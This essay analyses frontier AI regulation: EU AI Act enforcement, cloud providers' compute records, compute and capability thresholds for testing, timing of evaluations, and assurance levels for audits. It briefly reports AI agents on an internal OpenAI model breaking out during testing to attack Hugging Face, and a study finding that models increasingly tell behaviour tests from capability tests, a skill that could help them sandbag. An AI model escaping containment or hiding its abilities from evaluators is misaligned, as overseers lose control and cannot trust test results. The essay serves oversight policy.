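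The Commission has reported requests for information, but no evaluation of a model under Article 92 and no fine. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with tougher steps if necessary. The AI Office may need the companies' answers to decide what to test, so the absence of a reported evaluation or fine after four months isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. If the answers are incomplete, the Office would have clear grounds for an evaluation.

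### Does the Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

Virkkunen said on October 9 that the EU's rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a more doubtful view from The New York Times, which found it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

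This is a serious gap, since most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal model. The Commission would probably have a stronger case over the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Code helps somewhat by asking signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release. It also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the Code can't expand the set of models the Act covers. Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act would deal with internal models more directly.

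### Who checks the developers' claims?

The open letter also criticizes the most demanding duties for depending on developers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about training compute and test results. The similarly-safe exception and the exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator are good examples of the problem.

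Under that second exception, the developer has to start looking for evaluators early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it can still release the model, but it must take the missing evidence into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much weight the missing evidence should carry. Because there are so few evaluators, some developers will search in good faith and find none, while others may not try very hard. The AI Office's scoring system could help if the Office published the results, because a developer would then have to explain why it hadn't hired any of the groups with good scores.

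The AI Office has limited capacity to check all this. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people, and in September the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Office doesn't need to test every model, though, so it can concentrate on the most dangerous ones and on suspicious claims. A credible chance of being evaluated may also make developers more careful with their reports. For the hardest tests, the Office can borrow outside experts, but these experts have other jobs and come from the same small field as other organizations' evaluators, so they can't fully replace permanent staff.

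### Is a month of outside testing too much?

Delay is a stronger objection to the Code than to the Massachusetts bill, because the Code requires outside tests before release. Four weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals release new models every few months, and a delay could also keep defenders from using a helpful cybersecurity model.

Developers can reduce the delay by choosing evaluators early and letting them work while the company runs its own tests. They also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply, and small companies can ask the AI Office for help. But evaluators who start early may get an unfinished version, as AISI did at first with Mythos Preview. A short retest of the final version would catch some of the changes made after the early tests without adding another month.

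## What cloud providers could be made to check

Most of the American laws and bills, like the EU's AI Act, use a model's training compute to decide who is covered, and developers count that compute themselves. Cloud companies could check some of these counts because they rent chips to many developers and know how many ran and for how long.

A cloud company can have three roles in AI. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's finished Claude models, and develops its own Gemini models.

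| Role | What the company knows | Duties that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips for training | Who pays, which chips they use, how many and for how long | Identify the customer, keep records, report very large runs, be able to cut off the chips |
| Hosting another developer's finished model | Which version it offers, and usually how heavily customers use it | Confirm the version and any safeguards it runs, keep logs after an incident, withdraw the model if a regulator orders it |
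| Developing its own models | What any developer knows | The same tests, reports and audits as other developers |

Renting out chips doesn't qualify a company to judge whether a model trained on them is dangerous, so safety evaluations should stay with developers and verifiers. A company that hosts the model is somewhat closer to the risk and might notice if bioweapon filters like Anthropic's were missing, but only if it ran the filters itself or could see whether they were on.

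### What the chip records reveal

To estimate training compute, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the number of seconds they run. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 per second, so they reach 10^26 operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

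The provider knows a chip's maximum speed but may have to guess what share of it goes to useful operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The example assumes 40% of that, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data.

| What the customer rents | Operations at 40% of maximum speed | Operations at maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
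| 1,000 chips for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 50,000 chips for 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 chips for 58 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The records are most useful for ruling customers out. The customer with 1,000 chips can't have come close to 10^26 operations in a month, and the same is true of almost everyone else who rents from a cloud company. The customer with 50,000 chips for 30 days could have passed 10^26 but probably didn't. To find out, the provider would have to measure how busy the chips were or ask the customer.

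### What the records don't reveal

A customer may use a cloud provider's chips to train a model or to run a finished one for millions of people. The provider can probably tell which from network traffic, without reading the customer's files, because ordinary training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task.

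A provider also can't tell the purpose of a run from the total, because the same 10^26 operations could produce a chatbot or a video generator. Even if the provider knew the exact total and the purpose, someone would still have to test the model to find out whether it could help a beginner make a pathogen.

A developer can also split its work between cloud providers. If it rents 25,000 chips from each of two companies for 58 days, each company sees about 5 × 10^25 operations and has no reason to report a run above 10^26. Splitting one run across distant data centers is technically awkward, but it is easy to do the original training with one provider and then the reinforcement learning with another. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count both stages toward the threshold, but neither provider would see the total.

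A regulator could add up the pieces of a split training run if providers also reported smaller runs, perhaps from 10^25 operations. To count the compute correctly, it would also need to know when customers with different names were the same company.

### California's cluster duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required cloud companies to do some of these checks. It would have applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning machines with fast connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Their duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

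The operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the cluster for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. If the customer came back for another run of that size, the operator had to check again. It also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the machines and keep its records for seven years. It had to give those records to the Attorney General on request, but didn't otherwise have to report a large run.

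The bill's definition of a cluster was too narrow for this purpose. The 50,000 H100s in the example can together perform at most 5 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, only half of what the bill required, yet they could reach 10^26 operations in two months. They might have met the threshold if faster, less precise arithmetic counted, but the bill didn't specify which kind to count. A developer could easily have avoided the definition by using a slightly smaller cluster for slightly longer.

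The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. Developers had a similar duty, but only for models under their own control, so if somebody stole a model and ran it on rented chips, only the operator could shut it down. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a thief might not have rented enough for the duties to apply. The section didn't specify when an operator had to shut machines down, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it.

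A first violation of the cluster duties carried a penalty of at most $50,000. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the penalty was less than 0.05% of what a customer training one would spend on computing power.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud companies with foreign customers seven months before California lawmakers passed SB 1047. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined instructions from two presidents. In January 2021, President Trump ordered identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving on. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

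Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, contact information and internet addresses from all their customers, and verify the identities of the foreign ones. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it, making shell companies less useful. American providers would have had to require similar checks from their foreign resellers.

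The training reports were due within 15 days of a covered deal, or of the provider learning about one. They had to include:

- the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and end dates
- information about the chips and training practices
- how the customer would protect the finished model from theft, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

Providers didn't have to report any safety evaluations. The Bureau planned to publish later the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, and these could have included a compute threshold.

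A provider couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to ask questions. The Bureau defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it would infer that awareness from a provider's willful avoidance of the facts. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In another, an American company training a model for a foreign customer realizes partway through that the model will be more capable than planned, and the deal becomes reportable at that point. A company would have to consider a model's abilities only when it is doing the training itself and can see how the model is turning out.

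The penalties were far higher than California's. The maximum was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million rental, the maximum would be $200 million.

Biden left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. The identity checks came from an order Trump himself had issued, and their future is unclear.

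### The November 2026 rule is about export control

The US government now has a rule on cloud computing for AI, but it has nothing to do with safety testing. It stops Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips that they can't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives that as its purpose. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

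The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator also needs a license if it starts serving such a company later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Data centers already serving these companies have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions.

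Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

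A limit that low makes sense for keeping computing power away from Chinese companies, but it would be a poor way to find frontier models. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, however much computing power they use. An American company can rent any number of chips without triggering the rule. A Chinese company whose data center gets a license doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

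Safety regulators could still borrow from the rule. It counts "linked data centers" together when they share resources and work as a unified whole, which would cover a training run split between two buildings on one network, but not one whose successive stages take place at unrelated companies. The checks on ownership and on later changes in use would also help a regulator add up a developer's total compute.

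### Should cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a wider role for cloud companies, as intermediaries between the government and AI developers. It examines tasks including security, record keeping, verifying customers' identities, classifying workloads (for example, working out whether a customer is training a model) and compute accounting (adding up the operations a customer uses). Banks already do something similar when they identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

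The main advantage of having cloud providers check how much compute their customers use is that a regulator could find developers who haven't come forward. Auditors can't find them, because a developer that wrongly claims to be below the threshold never hires an auditor. The checks would also take little extra work, since providers already count chips and hours for billing.

Critics of SB 1047 often raised privacy concerns. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, complained that an early version didn't make clear how officials could demand customers' information or a shutdown, which "opens the door to troublesome government control". CCIA (2024), the technology trade group, objected to collecting personal data and to predicting whether customers intended to deploy a covered model. The bill that lawmakers passed instead required operators to assess whether customers intended to train one, which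 affects far fewer customers. It also let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details rather than information about an individual.

I think the privacy objection is much stronger against the Commerce proposal than against a duty that begins at several thousand chips. The proposal covered every rental, including free trials, so a foreign student trying out a server would have had to prove their identity. The narrower duty would mostly affect large companies, whose names and payment details the provider should already have.

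Competition is a more awkward problem, because some cloud companies develop models themselves. Google can already see roughly how many chips Anthropic rents from it. If the law also required it to find out what each run was for, it could learn when a rival's next model was due and perhaps what kind of model it was. A law could limit the questions to a standard form and require providers to send the answers straight to the government and keep them from their own model developers. Compliance would also cost small providers proportionately more. Some companies that commented on Commerce's planned identity checks warned that the power to block accounts could drive foreign customers to non-American clouds.

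Other commenters argued that malicious hackers can get past identity checks. This is probably true of someone renting a few servers with a stolen credit card, but a frontier training run is harder to hide. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 chips for 58 days would cost about $139 million, and a provider is likely to want to know who is paying. A determined developer could still use resellers, several shell companies or a provider in a country without such rules, so international coordination would matter.

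The hardest gap to close is that some of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, own their data centers and can train a model without renting chips. SB 1047's cluster duties would have applied only when "a customer" used the machines, so a developer using its own would have had nobody to identify. It would still have had a developer's duties, but no outside company could have contradicted its count. To check these developers, a verifier would need the company's own records, and perhaps evidence of how many chips it bought and how much electricity they used.

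### What the 2026 laws ask of them

The California and Illinois laws don't impose duties on cloud companies for renting out chips or hosting someone else's model, and the Massachusetts bill wouldn't either. A cloud company that trains its own frontier model has the same duties as any other developer of its size.

An Illinois auditor could still use a cloud provider's records. If a developer's training compute was in dispute, the materials it has to hand over could include its cloud bills. The auditor could then ask the provider to confirm them, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance. The Act doesn't require the provider to answer, so lawmakers could usefully add that duty. It would be small and would raise fewer privacy problems than regular reports on customers.

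The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also puts its regular duties on developers and verifiers. Its emergency orders might still reach a cloud company, because an order suspending a dangerous model binds anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer, as well as the developer itself. A host that kept selling access to the model after being notified would probably risk the same daily penalties as the developer. A company that only rented out the chips could argue that it wasn't participating.

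The Secretary of Commerce would first have to know which cloud companies to notify. The bill makes large developers register and disclose their addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't require them to name the companies that host their models or supply their chips. Adding those names to the registration form would take almost no work.

States could probably impose duties on cloud companies even if the original bill passed, because it overrides only state duties on AI developers. A company that only rents out chips isn't a developer under the bill, but Google is, because it also builds models. Google might therefore argue that a state couldn't make it report a customer's training run, even though a smaller competitor with no models of its own would have to. Trahan's planned rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in force, might avoid that odd result.

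## Compute, money or capability: deciding which models must be tested

Even with perfect chip records, lawmakers would still have to decide how much compute should trigger testing, or whether to use compute at all. Most schemes so far start with training compute, and the American ones usually add a criterion based on the developer's revenue or spending. Trump's executive order instead uses a criterion based on what a model can do.

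The choice matters a lot for some developers. Consider three invented ones:

- A giant earns $20 billion a year, spends about as much on AI, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations.
- A rich laboratory has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has no revenue.
- A small firm has downloaded an open model that another company trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. It has added 10^23 operations of its own to make the model better at designing viruses.

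| Scheme | Trigger | Giant | Rich laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Yes | Yes, once it offers the model in the EU | Probably not |
| California, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill | More than 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Yes | Basic duties only | No |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with higher tiers for revenue and AI spending together | Top tier | Lowest tier | No |
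| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A score on secret hacking benchmarks | If its model is good enough at hacking | Same | Same |

The small firm might have the most dangerous model of the three, but none of these schemes would reliably require it to be tested. The executive order wouldn't help because it measures only hacking ability.

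Of the American schemes in the table, only SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor. Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare companies that can't afford an auditor, but these thresholds can also exempt a developer that has little revenue but can clearly afford one. SB 1047 avoided this problem by basing its threshold on a model's training cost rather than its developer's revenue.

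The EU's threshold is more flexible than the others. A developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does.

### Six times parameters times tokens

A common rule for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of training tokens and by six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

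A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the American threshold. With 33 trillion tokens the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would escape, although nobody could tell the two apart by using them. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need only about 10^25 operations for the same 34 trillion tokens.

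Developers know these numbers, but outsiders often don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. When Epoch AI lacks them, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Such estimates can help a regulator decide which companies to question, but they are too imprecise to justify a fine.

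By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. There are surely more now. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If training runs keep growing at that rate, a developer would go from the EU's threshold to the American one in about two years. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

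### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the Illinois law both count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore be over 10^26.

The rule of six doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task rather than adjusting the model's parameters. The bill doesn't mention those attempts, but "computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include them. Commerce should state explicitly that they count, since a developer near the threshold would have an obvious reason to leave them out.

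Counting the original training run creates a problem for small firms. Suppose the virus firm had started from an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That training alone would put the firm's adapted model over the threshold. Under a literal reading of the bill, the firm might be a frontier developer, and so might a shop that had only fine-tuned the same model on its product catalogue. Both would then have to file the lowest tier's reports.

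SB 1047 handled this more neatly. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an adapted version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule exempts the shop, but it also exempts the virus firm, whose 10^23 operations are 1/300 of the threshold. Epoch describes discussions in the EU about exempting fine-tuned versions unless they significantly change the risk. That criterion addresses risk more directly, but somebody would have to measure the change.

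### Why lawmakers like compute

A developer has to book chips before training, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will use months before the model can be tested. The FRONTIER Act can therefore cover even companies that have only begun to train a model. Revenue is a slower signal. In Illinois, a company that earns its first $500 million this year becomes "large" only next year.

Compute is also a useful proxy for ability, according to Epoch AI's work on model counts, which points to the link between training compute and benchmark scores. Counting operations is easier than agreeing on what "meaningful help" with a weapon means, and a model can't lower its count by deliberately doing badly on tests.

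A high threshold also exempts most companies. SB 1047's supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new work because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million.

The flaw in the cost condition was that a fall in chip prices could exempt a model that was just as dangerous. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour in the cloud example, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. At $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, below the bill's $100 million threshold. Inside Global Tech explains that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million, which would only have risen with inflation.

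### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, largely because it judged models by their size and cost. He warned that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by ignoring them (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

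The virus firm shows that Newsom was right about small models, but that is a reason to add them to the law, not to leave the giant untested. His point about use is weaker still for catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies that nobody can enforce limits on what users do with a dangerous system once it exists, so the law has to regulate how companies develop it. A general-purpose chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing emails.

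A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It asks much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so he may have thought a crude threshold was good enough for a disclosure law. That distinction would be sensible, but his veto message seems to reject crude thresholds more generally.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

The main problem with a fixed compute threshold is that training methods keep improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold.

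A more recent experiment suggests slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, halving the compute needed for the same performance about every 13 months. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the American threshold, and couldn't test any secret methods that the big developers use.

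Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to get more ability from less compute. Training the stronger model may have taken 10^27 operations, but the usual definitions don't count those toward the new model's total.

Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, and an attacker can run hundreds of copies together, as happened at Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Some of that progress comes from extra training, which a training-compute threshold counts, but some comes from longer reasoning during use, which the threshold misses.

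OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare how well their models predict unseen text. This measure is called pretraining loss or perplexity, and lower is better. Unlike compute, it reflects gains in training efficiency.

OpenAI published these figures for 13 models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss on a logarithmic scale fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

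It isn't clear what this means for compute thresholds. If OpenAI's newer models are better mainly because it used more compute, the thresholds will cover them. If they are better because of more efficient training, smaller developers may soon get similar results below the thresholds. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment, suggests that both contributed. By its account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up its training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. In that case the fast pace may not last. The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

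Loss has its own serious gap, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). One worry, which Lorica also describes, is that developers would respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning.

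Comparing companies would also be hard because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the scores depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. A verifier could partly solve this by keeping its own secret test text and converting the scores to a common unit, such as loss per character. For now, loss would work better as an extra warning sign than as a legal trigger.

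### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Developers' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Lawmakers couldn't simply copy the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because the frameworks rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Several companies judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so the whole industry could become more dangerous without anyone crossing a threshold. Companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it, so a law based on these thresholds would let each developer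 decide when the law applied.

Even a well-written threshold is circular if it requires testing only for dangerous models, because somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law requires a test. A developer that would rather not know could skip the test and truthfully say that it had no evidence of danger. Trump's order doesn't solve this problem, because developers can choose whether to ask the NSA about a model.

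Some models might also deliberately do badly on the test. METR's *Notes* (2026) describes a November study in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behavior from tests of their abilities. This skill would help a model hide its abilities, though the finding doesn't show that these models do so.

### Compute first, then capability

Lawmakers could use compute to decide which models get a short first test, and the results to decide which need a longer one. They would then not need to know a model's capabilities before deciding whether to test it. For example, every model trained with more than 10^25 operations could go through a few days of mostly automated tests on biology, hacking and acting without supervision. Any model that scored above a set level would then get several weeks of expert testing, whatever its developer's revenue. Models above 10^26 would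 get the expert testing whatever their first score, in case the short tests missed something new.

If Epoch's count of 33 models grew to GovAI's forecast by the end of 2028, there would be roughly 20 to 80 new models a year to screen. A government institute might manage that many short tests, but it could not fully evaluate every model. The passing score would need a wide safety margin, because a quick test with a poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless.

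The scheme would cover the giant and the laboratory, but not the virus firm directly, since its 10^23 operations are far below any practical threshold. It could still cover the company that released the original model. An earlier version of SB 1047 counted a "hazardous capability" even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Testers could check for this by trying to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would have to do it before release, because nobody can recall an open model.

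The FRONTIER Act would make any compute threshold harder to keep up to date. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which is odd because better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. At the rate that Ho and colleagues found, models as capable as today's 10^26 models could need an eighth of the compute by the first review, and the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover them.

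The rule is defensible because, as chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies will train models with more than 10^26 operations, and many of those models will be well behind the best. Congress may also not want an official to extend the law to thousands of small firms without a vote.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should rise as models grow if the aim is to catch surprises in the most advanced ones, but fall if the aim is to catch any model that can help make a pathogen, because such models get cheaper to train while the pathogen stays just as dangerous. Since one threshold can't serve both aims, Congress could let the compute threshold for full testing rise as long as it also added a capability test that smaller models had to pass. Without such a test, the Under Secretary should be able to raise or lower the threshold.

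### When to test

SB 1047 would have imposed duties earliest in a model's development. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the requirement that a developer prepare for a full shutdown "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. The developer has no model to test at that point, but it can choose its tests, book outside evaluators and decide which results would make it stop.

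Testers can get early warning by examining checkpoints during training, but a partly trained model is usually weaker than the finished one, and a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning may be much weaker. Early tests are therefore useful for deciding when to tighten security, but they are poor evidence that the finished model is safe.

Testing before release is the most common approach, but it misses models that developers only use internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act would require a public report by the time a model goes on sale. For internal use, large developers would send the government a summary every three months, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face could be over long before the next summary.

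The most capable models should undergo their first serious test before internal deployment. Lawmakers would have to define internal deployment carefully, because researchers use unfinished models all the time. One option is to require the test before anyone gives a model tools and access to the company's ordinary network. The test also needs tight security, since OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke out. Delaying each major new model by a few days seems reasonable, though a delay of weeks would be hard on researchers who need to use it.

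Some tests still have to wait until just before release, because they assess filters and other safeguards that developers often finish late. Testers could also briefly retest the final version at that point.

People keep finding new ways to use a model after its release, so one round of tests isn't enough. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole periodically, rather than one model at a time. This approach suits developers that update their models constantly and use many of them internally. It also avoids arguments about whether a small update counts as a new model. As in Massachusetts, though, a fixed timetable would need an extra assessment after any big jump in compute or capability.

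## What evidence and access verification would require

Testing the right model at the right time achieves little if the testers see only what the developer chooses to show them, or if their report doesn't make clear what they did. Readers also need to know how far they can trust an audit, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusions, but not necessarily a safer company, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are inadequate.

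### The four assurance levels

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with the option of turning filters off; a few internal documents | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities, attacks the safeguards, interviews key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
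| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; compute records; staff in several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the tested model is the one customers get, compares written policy with practice | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Monitors models and compute continuously, reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year |
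| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and access for short-notice inspections | Looks for deliberate deception, including in the hardware | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes most of what the company says on trust and could miss an ability that is hard to draw out. At level 2, auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, which should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the records they sampled are typical of the rest.

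Level 3 auditors could detect most concealment, including large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed. But Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical reader wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high. Level 4 is meant to convince that reader by staying reliable even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Governments might eventually need it to check whether the US and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

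For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend at least level 1 for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026, with some investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

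Most of the missing requirements for level 4 are technical. Auditors would need logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, chips that produce verifiable records of what they have run, and thoroughly checked software for tracing how a developer produced each model. They would also take apart sample chips to look for tampering. These tools would be especially useful with developers that train on their own chips. Level 4 also requires several independently chosen audit teams, unannounced visits, and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

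None of the current schemes matches a single level exactly. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is typical of level 1, although the Code also gives evaluators some of the deeper access of level 2. An auditor in Illinois can demand many of the internal records that level 2 requires, but the Illinois Act doesn't mention access to the models. In Massachusetts, an evaluator who attempted a level 2 audit every 120 days might finish one just as the next was due.

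The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. An audit of OpenAI's public models in early July would have missed the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could also have found that Anthropic's bioweapon filters worked well without noticing that they were off for contractors. Or a company might protect its public product well but its stored models badly, so that a thief could copy a model and run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

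### What each kind of access shows

A verifier with only the public interface can test the finished product, including its filters, but needs a version with the safeguards off to measure what the model can do. Testing both versions also helps, because a broken filter matters much less if the unprotected model can't help anyone make a pathogen.

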